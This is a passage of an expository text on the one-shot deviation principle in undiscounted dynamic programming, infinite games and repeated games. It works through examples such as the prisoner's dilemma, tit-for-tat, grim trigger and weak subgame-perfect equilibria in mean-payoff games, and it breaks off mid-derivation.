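The proof starts with a plan that no single-period deviation can improve. By the backward step, following any other plan for n periods and then returning to the original is no better than following the original throughout. No reward is negative, so the original plan earns at least zero after the return. The original plan's total value is therefore at least as high as what the other plan earns in its first n periods. This holds for every n, and those earnings approach the other plan's total value as n grows, so the other plan can't be better.

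Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, states the result using upper bounds. If a nonnegative function of the state is at least the immediate reward plus the function's expected value in the next state, whatever the person does, then no plan can earn more than this function from any state. The value of an unimprovable plan is such a function, so no other plan can beat it.

Without discounting, however, the Bellman equation can have many solutions. In Strauch's example with final rewards of 1 − 1/i, any constant of at least 1 solves it. Peerzada reports that, with countably many actions, the highest attainable value is the smallest nonnegative solution, which is 1 in this example.

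Ross applies Blackwell's result to a gambler who wants to reach a certain fortune before going broke. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so the total expected reward is the probability of success. Suppose the goal is 4 dollars, the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.6, and she can bet any whole number of dollars up to what she has. If she starts with 2 dollars and always bets 1 dollar, she reaches the goal with probability 9/13, or about 0.69.

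Betting more than she needs to reach the goal never helps, so the only other bet to consider is 2 dollars when she has 2. That bet would succeed with probability 0.6. Comparing it with betting 1 dollar is enough to show that always betting 1 dollar is optimal, even among strategies that could keep her gambling forever.

Strauch's 1966 result for costs shows that a plan is optimal if it always chooses an action that minimises the immediate cost plus the expected value of V* in the next state, where V* is the lowest cost that any plan can achieve from each state. In place of V*, the one-shot check uses the cost of returning to the plan being checked.

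In Ann's debt, the lowest possible cost, V*, is 0, because she can roll the debt over for ever. Strauch's test therefore compares a cost of 1 for repaying now with 0 for waiting, and "repay now" fails. The one-shot check compares 1 for repaying now with 1 for repaying next period, and "repay now" passes. Strauch's test gives the right answer, but we must already know V* to use it.

Ross shows that Blackwell's result does not carry over to costs, using a problem equivalent to this debt in which one can pay 1 now or wait at no cost. Strauch's test does not carry over to rewards either. In his example with final rewards of 1 − 1/i, the optimal value is 1 in every state. Moving on to the next state therefore always appears to preserve that value, but somebody who always moves on gets nothing.

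| | No one-shot deviation from the plan is profitable | Each action is best if optimal play follows |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted rewards, never negative | The plan is optimal (Blackwell) | The plan may be worthless (waiting for ever for 1 − 1/i) |
| Undiscounted costs, never negative | The plan may not be optimal (repaying the debt) | The plan is optimal (Strauch) |

Ross also shows that Blackwell's result still holds with negative rewards if, after the person follows any other plan for n periods, the expected value of returning to the original plan does not stay below zero by some fixed amount as n grows. In a discounted problem with bounded payoffs, that value shrinks to zero when discounted back to the start. In the debt example it is −1 for every n, because Ann still has to repay.

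For costs, the one-shot check is also reliable if there are finitely many states and actions, the plan depends only on the current state, and every one-shot deviation is strictly worse. Ross proves this by introducing a discount factor close enough to 1 that the strict inequalities still hold. The plan is therefore optimal in the discounted problem, and it remains optimal as the discount factor approaches 1. Neither version of the debt meets all these conditions. When δg = 1, waiting once costs the same as repaying. Waiting is strictly worse when δg is above 1, but the present value of the debt can then take infinitely many values, so there are infinitely many states.

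### Games in which only finished plays have payoffs

In *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, Abramsky and Winschel (2018) prove a one-deviation principle without assuming continuity. This seems to contradict the centipede example, in which the profile passed every single-period check but was not subgame-perfect.

The explanation is in how the game is set up. Players move one at a time, and only plays that end have payoffs. A strategy profile must lead to an end from every point in the game, including points it would never reach. In the centipede game, the profile in which player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops meets this requirement. But the play in which nobody ever stops has no payoff, so the comparison leaves out player 2's profitable deviation.

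Abramsky and Winschel also define subgame perfection differently. They call a profile subgame-perfect if, at every point, the player who moves could not do better by changing that one choice. Capucci and colleagues object that this is closer to the one-shot condition than to the usual requirement of a Nash equilibrium after every history. If so, the principle that Abramsky and Winschel prove nearly restates their definition.

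Continuity is nevertheless unnecessary if we compare only plays that end. A deviation that leads to an end departs from the original strategy only finitely many times, so the backward step applies to it. If player 2 has to stop eventually, she can't do better than the 1/2 she gets by stopping at turn 2.

Whether we can ignore endless plays depends on their payoffs. Abramsky and Winschel analyse a game in which two players, A and B, take turns to stop or continue, and whoever stops first gets 0 while the other gets 1. Suppose A always stops and B always continues. A gets 0 whether it stops now or at a later turn, so no one-shot deviation is profitable. But if playing for ever would give A 1/2, A would gain by never stopping, and the profile would not be subgame-perfect in the usual sense.

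In another of their examples, the dollar auction, ignoring endless play does no harm. Two players take turns raising their bids for a prize, and the loser must also pay what they bid. Abramsky and Winschel show that a profile meets their definition only if one player always gives up and the other always continues. If A is the one who gives up and has bid n, giving up now costs n, while raising the bid by 1 and giving up at the next turn costs n + 1. B is willing to continue as long as the prize is worth at least one more raise. If neither ever gives up, both lose without limit, and Capucci and colleagues give this play a payoff of minus infinity. A would therefore do worse by never giving up, so the profile is also subgame-perfect in the usual sense.

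In a repeated game, every play is endless, so Abramsky and Winschel's version does not apply. Capucci and colleagues extend the framework to include endless plays. They assume that payoffs are continuous at infinity in order to prove that the one-shot condition implies subgame perfection for such plays.

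## Long-run average payoffs, where a single period has no weight

A discount factor close to 1 describes a very patient player. Many theorists go further and drop discounting altogether, so that players care only about their long-run average payoff. This is the limit, as n grows, of the average over the first n periods:

(u₀ + u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)/n.

Computer scientists call the long-run average payoff the mean payoff. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, compares it with payoffs in finite and discounted games. In a game with a fixed last period, cooperation can unravel backward from the end, though real players seldom know which period will be the last. In a discounted game, we have to know the discount factor δ precisely. If an equilibrium for long-run averages meets a uniformity condition, it is almost an equilibrium in every sufficiently long finite game.

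When the long-run average exists, the discounted average approaches it as δ approaches 1. In the plan where Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other, Ann's discounted average of (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ) rises towards 1.5, her long-run average. But the long-run average does not always exist. If they both cooperate for one period, defect for two, cooperate for four, defect for eight and so on, each player's average keeps swinging between about 5/3 and 7/3. A common convention is to use the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, which is 5/3 here.

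### Plans that pass every check

Suppose Ann and Bob cooperate after every history. If Ann defects once, she gets 4 instead of 3 in that period, which raises her average over n periods by 1/n. This gain shrinks to zero as n grows, so her long-run average doesn't change. Nor does it change if she defects a thousand times, or even in every square-numbered period, since the first n periods contain only about √n of those. But if she defects in every second period, her long-run average rises to 3.5, and if she always defects, it rises to 4.

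The plan therefore passes every one-shot check but is not even a Nash equilibrium. With discounting, Ann's gain from each defection was 1 − δ, which vanishes as δ approaches 1, while her gain from endless defection remains 1. Long-run averages are not lower semicontinuous, because defecting for n periods and then returning to the plan gives her an average payoff of 3 however large n is, but never returning gives her 4.

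A plan need not be cooperative to pass the one-shot deviation test. If a plan's actions depend only on the date and not on what anyone has done, a one-shot deviation changes payoffs in a single period, so it cannot change anyone's average. Every such plan therefore passes, including the one in which Ann always cooperates and Bob always defects. That plan gives Ann −1 in every period, although she could guarantee herself 1 by always defecting.

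Plans that react to a deviation for a limited time also pass the one-shot check. Suppose that after a defection from cooperation both players defect for one period and then return to cooperating, whatever happened in that period. A single defection still leaves Ann's average at 3. This plan is self-enforcing, because each time Ann defects against a cooperating Bob she gets 4 and then at most 1, an average of at most 2.5. But the one-shot check can't distinguish this plan from unconditional cooperation, because a single defection gains zero in both.

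Grim punishment is different, because one departure changes all later play. If Ann defects once, her average falls from 3 to 1, and the one-shot check detects this loss. It can also detect gains. If the plan is to defect until somebody cooperates and then cooperate forever, a single act of cooperation raises Ann's average from 1 to 3, so the plan fails the check. Failing still proves that a profitable deviation exists, since a one-shot deviation is itself a deviation, but passing no longer proves that there is none.

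### Verifying equilibria directly

Theorists who use long-run averages therefore have to compare a plan with every possible deviation. In 1976 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, did this and proved that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give the players any individually rational payoffs that some mixture of the stage game's outcomes yields on average. Aumann and Shapley's version was published as *Long-term competition* (1994), which presents such games as models of continuing rivalry between nations.

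In Sorin's short proof, the players follow an agreed sequence of actions. If a player deviates in period n, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff until the player's average payoff is within 1/n of what the agreement provides, and then everyone returns to the agreement.

Suppose the agreement is to cooperate, and count periods from 1. If Ann first defects in period 10, her average is 31/10 = 3.1. This is within the allowed margin of 1/10 from 3, so Bob does nothing. If she defects again in period 11, her average rises to 35/11, or about 3.18, which exceeds 3 by more than the new margin of 1/11. Bob therefore defects in period 12, Ann gets at most 1, and her average falls to 3 or less. They then go back to cooperating.

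To verify the plan, we consider all of Ann's strategies at once. If she deviates finitely many times, she eventually gets 3 in every period, so her average is 3. If she deviates infinitely often, her average returns infinitely often to within a margin of 3, and that margin shrinks to zero, so her average cannot converge to anything higher. Bob has no reason to skip a punishment, because if Ann follows the plan from now on, at most one finite punishment remains, and a finite number of periods does not affect his long-run average.

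The overtaking criterion also models patient players, but under it a single period's payoff matters. A player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. If Ann defects once against unconditional cooperation, her total stays 1 higher forever, so unconditional cooperation now fails the one-shot check. Punishments must outweigh the gain from defecting, and the one-period punishment above does, since Ann gains 1 by defecting and then loses 2. But a punisher's own losses now count too, so a player who loses by punishing needs a further reason to do it.

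The principle can still fail under the overtaking criterion. If Ann's debt of 1 carries no interest, "repay now" again passes every one-shot check, because repaying a period later leaves her with the same total from then on. But if she never repays, her total stays 1 higher forever.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in games on graphs. The players move a token along arrows between finitely many points, called vertices, and whoever owns the current vertex chooses the next arrow. Such games can model software and its surroundings, each with its own goals. Because the equivalence fails, Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015), in *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, distinguished solution concepts that each set a condition a strategy profile must meet after every history.

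| Concept | Deviations that must not be profitable |
|---|---|
| Very weak subgame-perfect equilibrium | Those with a single departure from the plan |
| Weak subgame-perfect equilibrium | Those with finitely many departures |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | All deviations |

A very weak equilibrium is thus a profile in which every player's strategy is unimprovable.

Brihaye and colleagues prove that very weak and weak equilibria are equivalent. The proof uses the backward step from the discounted case. If no single departure is profitable, a player can undo finitely many departures one at a time, starting with the last, and never lose by it. The step works here for any payoff function because a complete play has the same payoff whichever point in the play the player judges it from, so a comparison made at the last departure also holds at the first.

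Weak and full equilibria can differ even in a very small game. Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016), in *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria*, describe a game in which two players alternate, and each can quit or pass. The payoffs below fit the players' rankings of the outcomes. We can treat them as long-run averages if the players receive these amounts in every period once someone has quit, or for as long as both keep passing.

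| How play goes | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann quits | 1 | 0 |
| Bob quits | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever quits | 0 | 2 |

Suppose Ann always passes and Bob always quits. Ann gets 2, and would get only 1 by quitting. If Bob passes once, he quits at his next turn and still gets 1. The profile is therefore a weak equilibrium, but not a full one, because Bob would get 2 by passing forever.

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Suppose Ann's strategy has her quit at some turn. Quitting there is worthwhile only if passing would not lead to Bob quitting, so after a pass either Ann quits later or nobody does. If Ann is the next to quit, Bob would do better to quit just before her and get 1 instead of 0. If nobody quits, Ann would do better to quit at her next turn. So Ann never plans to quit. But then Bob's best reply is to pass for ever, which gives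 Ann 0, and she would rather quit.

In some games the two concepts agree because a player can secure the whole gain from a deviation in finite time. *Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with omega-regular Boolean objectives* (2018) proves that they agree in games where each player wins by reaching a target and otherwise loses. A player who deviates to reach the target can then return to the plan and still win.

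### Existence and computation

Weak equilibria exist under far broader conditions than full ones. A payoff function is prefix-independent if changing any finite opening of a play does not change the payoff, as with long-run averages. Bruyère and colleagues prove that every game on a finite graph with prefix-independent payoffs has a weak equilibrium that needs only finite memory.

Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, gives a shorter existence proof for mean-payoff games and a way to describe all their weak equilibria. The method labels each vertex with the least payoff its owner would accept from there. A play is consistent with the labels if it gives the owner of every vertex it visits at least that vertex's label. The weak negotiation function then revises the labels:

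new label at v = the maximum, over arrows from v to w, of the owner's lowest payoff in any consistent play from w.

The formula describes a one-shot deviation. The owner chooses one arrow, and then everyone, including the owner, follows some play that the labels allow. Brice proves that a play is the outcome of a weak equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with some labels that the function leaves unchanged.

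We can try this on the quitting game, starting with labels so low that every play is consistent.

| Round | Label at Ann's turn | Label at Bob's turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the first round, each player can get 1 by quitting, whereas passing might lead to 0. In the second round, if Ann passes, Bob's label now excludes any play in which Ann quits later, and Ann's excludes endless passing. Bob must therefore quit at some point, which guarantees Ann 2. The third round changes nothing, so the weak equilibria are those in which Bob eventually quits.

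*Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2022) handles full equilibria with the original negotiation function, which lets the owner of a vertex deviate as often as they like. When Ann's label is 2 and Bob's is 1, Ann can never quit, since quitting gives her only 1. Bob can then pass forever and get 2, so his label rises to 2. No play gives both players 2, so the calculation correctly shows that there is no full equilibrium.

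Brice also proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a mean-payoff game has a weak equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies in a given interval. When such an equilibrium exists, a set of labels and a play form a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. But no fast general method can decide whether such an equilibrium exists unless every problem with quickly checkable certificates has a fast method. The main technical difficulty was showing that the labels never need too many digits.

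The same question about full equilibria is also NP-complete, so by this measure weak equilibria are no easier computationally. Their negotiation function is much simpler, though, because it only has to consider one deviation at a time. Early on, researchers worked on algorithms for weak equilibria partly because full equilibria had proved difficult, but that reason is less compelling now.

### Is a weak equilibrium good enough?

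The main objection to weak equilibrium is that a player may still gain by abandoning the plan forever. Bruyère and colleagues show that if payoffs are prefix-independent and the players can get from any vertex to any other, every possible outcome is the outcome of some weak equilibrium. After each deviation, the players return to the start and begin the agreed play again, so a single deviation changes nobody's payoff. The same construction works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it would support giving Ann −1 forever, even though full equilibria must give each player at least 1.

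The case for the weak concept is strongest when something outside the game punishes players who keep deviating. Bruyère and colleagues imagine an outside agent who punishes each deviation with a small fixed probability, so a player who deviates once will probably go unpunished, but one who deviates infinitely often is certain to be caught. They compare this with the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, which temporarily restricts the bandwidth of users who break its rules.

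Players can sometimes reach an approximate equilibrium on their own by randomising. In the quitting game, suppose Bob always quits and Ann quits with a small probability p at each of her turns. If Bob passes for ever, Ann eventually quits and he gets 0, so he prefers to quit and get 1. Ann gets 2 − p when it is her turn and could get 2 by always passing, so nobody can gain more than p by deviating after any history. It is an open question whether every mean-payoff game has such an approximate equilibrium for every margin above zero. Brice suggests that another variant of the negotiation function might resolve it.

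## Carrying out the check on strategies with finitely many states

With discounted payoffs, a strategy profile that passes every one-shot check is subgame-perfect, but there are infinitely many histories to check. In most strategies that economists propose, many histories lead to the same plan for future play, so a single calculation covers all of those histories.

Under grim trigger, all that matters about a history is whether it contains a defection. Of the 349,525 histories that a ten-period strategy must cover, only ten, one for each period, contain none, and after these the players cooperate. After the other 349,515 they defect, and they keep defecting whatever happens next.

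### Strategies as automata

Game theorists write a strategy profile with finitely many states as an automaton. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) builds one from a set of states, a starting state, an action for each player in each state, and a transition rule that gives the next state for every combination of actions, including combinations the plan does not call for. Each state stands for a set of histories after which the plan for the rest of the game is the same.

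Grim trigger has two states, "cooperate" and "punish". Play starts in "cooperate", moves to "punish" after any period in which somebody defects, and then stays there.

If two histories lead to the same state, a player's continuation payoffs from following the plan and from any given one-shot deviation are the same after both, so both histories give the same inequality. If each player has b actions, checking an automaton with m states and n players requires m × n × (b − 1) inequalities. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is two per state, or one per state if the plan treats Ann and Bob alike.

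Only the plan has to be this simple, because the principle also covers deviations that no finite automaton could describe.

Some plans need infinitely many states. In Sorin's plan for long-run averages, the players tolerate a margin of 1/n in period n, so they have to keep track of the date and each other's average payoffs. With discounting, a finite automaton can approximate any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, cite a 1988 theorem by Ehud Kalai and William Stanford that for any ε > 0, some finite automaton gives each player a payoff within ε of the equilibrium payoff, and no deviation from it gains more than ε after any history. Burkov and Chaib-draa point out that this is useful for software agents, which need strategies with finite descriptions because their memory and computing power are limited.

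### From states to inequalities

Let V(q) be a player's continuation payoff in state q when everybody follows the plan, u(q) the player's stage payoff there, and q′ the state that comes next. Then

V(q) = (1 − δ)u(q) + δV(q′).

There is one such equation for each state, so there are as many equations as unknowns, and because δ is below 1 they have exactly one solution. The next step is to test every other action a that the player could take in q. If u(q,a) is the stage payoff from a and V(q,a) is the value of the state it leads to, the plan passes when

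(1 − δ)u(q,a) + δV(q,a) ≤ V(q).

The plan is subgame-perfect if and only if this holds for every player and every alternative action in every state that some history can reach, including states that play reaches only after a deviation.

We can try this on the plan in which Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other, adding the rule that any departure leads to permanent defection. There are three states: Ann is the victim, Bob is the victim, or both defect. Write A for Ann's value when she is the victim and B for her value when Bob is. Each depends on the other, so we have to solve two equations together:

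A = −(1 − δ) + δB

B = 4(1 − δ) + δA

The solution is A = (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ), as before, and B = (4 − δ)/(1 + δ). Ann's inequalities are then as follows.

- When she is the victim, she can defect and get 1 in this and every later period. She has no reason to if 1 ≤ (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ), which means δ ≥ 2/3.
- When Bob is the victim, she can cooperate, for 3 today and 1 in every later period. This is never profitable, since 3 − 2δ is below (4 − δ)/(1 + δ) for every δ.
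- When both defect, cooperating gives her −1 today instead of 1 and changes nothing later.

Bob's inequalities are the same with the roles reversed, so the plan is self-enforcing when δ is at least 2/3. It fails at δ = 0.5, as the minmax floor already implied.

### Grim punishment

Under grim trigger, each player's value is 3 in the "cooperate" state and 1 in the "punish" state. The inequalities are

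cooperate: 4(1 − δ) + δ × 1 ≤ 3, which holds if δ ≥ 1/3;

punish: −1(1 − δ) + δ × 1 ≤ 1, which always holds.

At δ = 1/3 exactly, a defector breaks even, so the plan still passes.

The "punish" inequality has to be checked too, because it can fail even when the "cooperate" inequality holds. Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1, but mutual defection gives 0 to player 1 and −2 to player 2. In the "cooperate" state, grim trigger passes for player 1 if δ ≥ 1/3 and for player 2 if δ ≥ 1/5. In the "punish" state, player 2 gets −2 by defecting but could get −1 in the current period by cooperating. The gain from doing so once is 1 − δ, so grim trigger is not subgame-perfect in this game for any δ < 1.

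### Win-stay, lose-shift

Under grim trigger, players never return to cooperation after a defection. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player cooperates in the first period, then cooperates if both players took the same action last period and defects if they took different actions. The name comes from an equivalent description of the rule, in which a player repeats an action that just earned a payoff of 3 or 4 and switches after a payoff of 1 or −1.

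There are again two states. In the "cooperate" state, a lone defection produces a mismatch, so both players defect in the next period. Their actions then match, and they go back to cooperating. The value of the "defect" state is therefore 1 today and 3 afterwards, or

(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 3 = 1 + 2δ.

The inequalities are

cooperate: 4(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 2δ) ≤ 3, which simplifies to (2δ − 1)(1 − δ) ≥ 0 and holds if δ ≥ 1/2;

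defect: −1(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 2δ) ≤ 1 + 2δ, which simplifies to δ² ≤ 1 and always holds.

A player who cooperates alone in the "defect" state loses 2 today and causes another mismatch, which delays the return to cooperation by a period.

The rule extends to groups under the name "all-or-none": cooperate if everybody did the same thing last period, and otherwise defect. Suppose each of n people can contribute 1 to a common fund, and the total, multiplied by a factor r between 1 and n, is divided equally among them. If all contribute, each gets r − 1. Somebody who withholds a contribution saves 1 and loses r/n of it from their own share, so the immediate gain is 1 − r/n. Next period nobody contributes, which costs the defector r − 1. The "cooperate" inequality is then

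1 − r/n ≤ δ(r − 1).

With five people and r = 2, the condition requires δ ≥ 0.6. As δ approaches 1, it becomes r ≥ 2n/(n + 1). *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) reports the same threshold for players who do not discount.

### Punishment for k periods

Suppose that after any defection from cooperation, both players defect for k periods and then cooperate again, whatever they did in the meantime. The automaton has k + 1 states because it must track how many periods of punishment remain. With j periods left, a player expects a payoff of 1 in each of those periods and 3 in every period after, which gives a value of 1 + 2δʲ.

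In the "cooperate" state the inequality is

4(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 2δᵏ) ≤ 3.

Dividing by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 1.

This form is easier to interpret. A defector gains 1 today, by getting 4 instead of 3, and then loses 2 in each of the next k periods, by getting 1 instead of 3.

With j periods of punishment left, the inequality is

−1(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 2δʲ⁻¹) ≤ 1 + 2δʲ.

The left side is smaller by 2(1 − δ), so this always holds. Cooperating alone costs 2 today and does not shorten the countdown.

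| Periods of punishment | Smallest δ that passes | Value just after a defection, if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 1.125 |
| Forever | 0.333 | 1 |

Most of the benefit of a longer punishment comes from the second period. After that, extra periods barely lower the threshold, but each one further reduces both players' payoffs after a defection. If defections sometimes happen by accident, this is a reason to prefer the shortest punishment that passes the check.

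One-period punishment has the same threshold as win-stay, lose-shift, but the two strategies differ after both players defect in the "cooperate" state. Under one-period punishment they defect again next period, while under win-stay, lose-shift they cooperate. This difference does not appear in any of the inequalities, because each one covers a deviation by only one player.

### Several decisions in one period

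In the prisoner's dilemma, a player makes one decision per period. When a period contains several decisions, we have to be careful about what counts as one deviation.

Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, study repeated games with a known last period, in which cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma normally unravels from the end. They let every player pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary after seeing each period's actions. The intermediary returns the deposits when the game ends, except to the first player who deviated.

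Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma twice, with a deposit of 1 after the first period and none after the second. The plan is to cooperate and pay the deposit, but to defect and pay nothing once anyone has departed from this. Payoffs are discounted totals, without the factor 1 − δ. If Ann follows the plan, she gets 3 − 1 in the first period and 3 + 1 in the second, for a total of 2 + 4δ. If she defects in the first period and keeps her money, she gets 4 + δ.

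Defecting and then withholding the deposit counts as one deviation, because the plan calls for no payment after a defection. It is unprofitable if 2 + 4δ ≥ 4 + δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. Somebody who assumed that Ann would still pay after defecting would compare the plan with 3 + δ and wrongly conclude that δ ≥ 1/3 was enough. At δ = 0.5, Ann gets 4 by following the plan, 3.5 by defecting and paying, and 4.5 by defecting and withholding the deposit.

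If the plan instead requires a defector to pay the deposit anyway, withholding it after defecting is a second deviation, and Ann's choice of action passes the check at δ = 0.5. But her decision about the deposit needs its own check, including after she has defected. The plan fails in that case, because she will never get the money back and so gains 1 by keeping it. A one-shot deviation changes a single decision, and a player may make more than one decision in a period.

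The original plan passes its other checks when δ ≥ 2/3. After cooperating in the first period, Ann prefers to pay if −1 + 4δ ≥ δ, which holds when δ ≥ 1/3. In the second period she gets 4 either by defecting or by cooperating and collecting her refund, so a deposit of 1 is just large enough. After a deviation, both players defect, which is the best reply in a single play. Paying a deposit then can only lose money or delay getting it back.

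Salizzoni and colleagues use the same check to prove that suitable deposits enforce a sequence of actions in every sufficiently long finite game if permanent reversion to an equilibrium of the stage game would enforce it with margin to spare in an infinite game.

### Searching for equilibria by computer

So far we have tested a given plan. Burkov and Chaib-draa also use a program to search for the payoffs that subgame-perfect equilibria can produce. For two players, it starts with a square that contains every possible pair of payoffs. It then repeatedly discards squares that cannot contain an equilibrium payoff and divides each remaining square into four.

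In the version without randomisation, the program keeps a payoff pair v if it can find actions a and a continuation payoff pair w in the remaining squares that meet two conditions. First, v must equal (1 − δ)u(a) + δw. Second, no player can gain by deviating once from a if their continuation payoff then falls to the lowest that any remaining square allows. The second condition is the one-shot inequality with that lowest payoff as the punishment.

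The running game at δ = 0.25 shows how the program rules out mutual cooperation, if we ignore the width of the squares. At the start, the lowest payoff in the square is −1. A defector punished with this payoff would get 4 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 2.75, which is less than 3, so the pair (3, 3) survives the first round. But a player can always get at least 1 today by defecting, so every surviving payoff is at least 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In the next round, even the harshest punishment therefore gives a defector at least 0.5, and defecting yields at least 4 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 3.125. This is more than 3, so the program discards (3, 3), which agrees with the result that grim trigger fails when δ is below 1/3.

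The surviving squares become the states of an automaton, which moves to the square containing w if the players follow the plan and to the square with a player's lowest payoff if that player deviates. Because the squares have some width l, the plan is only approximately self-enforcing. Burkov and Chaib-draa prove that no deviation from it gains more than 2l/(1 − δ), so the squares must be smaller when players are more patient. In a small coordination game, reducing the allowed error from 0.5 to 0.025 increased the computing time from 15 to 1,750 seconds.

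Many games have too many states for a program like this. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, instead train neural networks to play, and use the one-shot deviation principle as a "local approximation". One network, the critic, estimates a player's payoff from each available action if everyone follows their current strategies afterwards. The estimated gain from a one-shot deviation is the difference between two of these estimates. Training raises total payoffs while keeping the estimated gains small. The aim is a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate their actions through a shared signal.

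Lee and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is approximately such an equilibrium, with an error that grows in proportion to the critic's. The proof assumes a limit on the critic's error, which the training method does not guarantee. In their test on a shared orchard that players can overharvest, they used the critic's own estimates to measure the remaining incentive to deviate, so an error in the critic could cause a failure and also hide it. Their discount factor was 0.99, so by the ε/(1 − δ) bound, gains too small to notice at single decisions could add up to a hundred times as much.

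In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 5, the method reached mutual cooperation while two of the standard methods moved towards mutual defection. Each episode lasted 25 rounds. If the game really ends there, a player gains 2 by defecting in the last round, so constant cooperation would fail the exact check.

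## Why checking only the agreed path is not enough

Many of the states in the automata above occur only after somebody has deviated. Checking one-shot deviations only at histories that occur when everyone follows the plan skips these states, so it would miss empty threats like Colin's and can't establish subgame perfection. But a Nash equilibrium allows empty threats, so the limited check might seem enough for that weaker standard. Ali asks students to test the conjecture that a profile is a Nash equilibrium if and only if no one-shot deviation is profitable at any history on the path of play.

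The conjecture is right that a Nash equilibrium has no profitable one-shot deviation at any history that play reaches, since such a deviation would also raise the player's payoff from the start. But a profile can pass this check and still not be a Nash equilibrium. Ali's exercise shows this with tit-for-tat in the running game. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first period and then copies the other player's previous move.

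### The deviation that the shortcut misses

Suppose δ is 0.3 and both players use tit-for-tat. They always cooperate, and each gets 3. If Ann defects in period 0 and then returns to tit-for-tat, she copies Bob's cooperation in period 1 while he copies her defection. From then on they take turns exploiting each other, so Ann gets 4, −1, 4, −1 and so on. As before, this has a discounted average of

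(4 − δ)/(1 + δ) = 3.7/1.3, or about 2.85.

So she loses by defecting once. The same comparison applies in every later period on the path, because both players have always cooperated until then, so the profile passes the on-path check. But if Ann defects in every period, she gets 4 − 3δ = 3.1, the same as against grim trigger, which means tit-for-tat is not even a Nash equilibrium at this δ.

The flaw in tit-for-tat is that it requires Ann to cooperate while Bob punishes her first defection, which gives her a continuation payoff of (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ), or about 0.15. If she defects again instead, both players defect in the same period, so both keep defecting and she gets 1 in every period. This second defection is a one-shot deviation that gains her about 0.85. The full check includes it, but the on-path check does not, because it happens at a history that never arises if both players follow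 the plan.

The formula for adding up one-shot gains gives the same answer. The first defection gains −0.154 and the second gains 0.846, so together they are worth −0.154 + 0.3 × 0.846, or 0.1. The first defection looks unprofitable only if we assume that Ann will then follow a bad instruction.

This failure does not depend on the distant future. Ann defects forever, but she departs from tit-for-tat only twice, because once both players have defected, following tit-for-tat also means defecting.

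### Tit-for-tat after every history

Tit-for-tat depends only on the last period's actions, so four comparisons for Ann cover all histories. Bob's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Last period | Ann follows tit-for-tat | Ann deviates once | Passes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, or there was none | 3 | (4 − δ)/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Only Ann defected | (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ) | 1 | δ ≥ 2/3 |
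| Only Bob defected | (4 − δ)/(1 + δ) | 3 | δ ≤ 1/4 |
| Both defected | 1 | (4δ − 1)/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 2/3 |

Only the first row is on the path. The second row requires Ann to be patient enough to accept a punishment now so that she can exploit Bob next period. The third requires her to be so impatient that she would rather retaliate against Bob than forgive him and restore cooperation. No δ satisfies both conditions, so tit-for-tat is never subgame-perfect in this game.

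To find out when tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium, we need Ann's best reply when Bob plays it. His next action depends only on her last one, so she faces just two situations, one where he is about to cooperate and one where he is about to defect. By the dynamic programming argument, some policy that assigns one action to each situation is optimal. From the start of the game, these policies lead her to cooperate forever, defect forever, or alternate, beginning with a defection. Cooperating forever does at least as well as alternating when δ ≥ 1/4, and at least as well as defecting forever when δ ≥ 1/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/3. When δ is at least 1/4 but below 1/3, the on-path check passes even though Ann would gain by defecting forever.

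### The single discount factor in the textbooks

Teaching materials often give a different result. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* reports that tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect at only one value of the discount factor, which it calls "an unrealistic knife-edge condition". A Northwestern University handout, *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that this value is 1/2 in a game where players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

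Whether such a value exists depends on the payoffs. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the lone defector's payoff and S the lone cooperator's. The first and third rows of the table compare the same two streams in opposite directions, so both can pass only if the streams are worth the same. The second and fourth rows are related in the same way. This gives two equations:

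T + δS = (1 + δ)R

S + δT = (1 + δ)P

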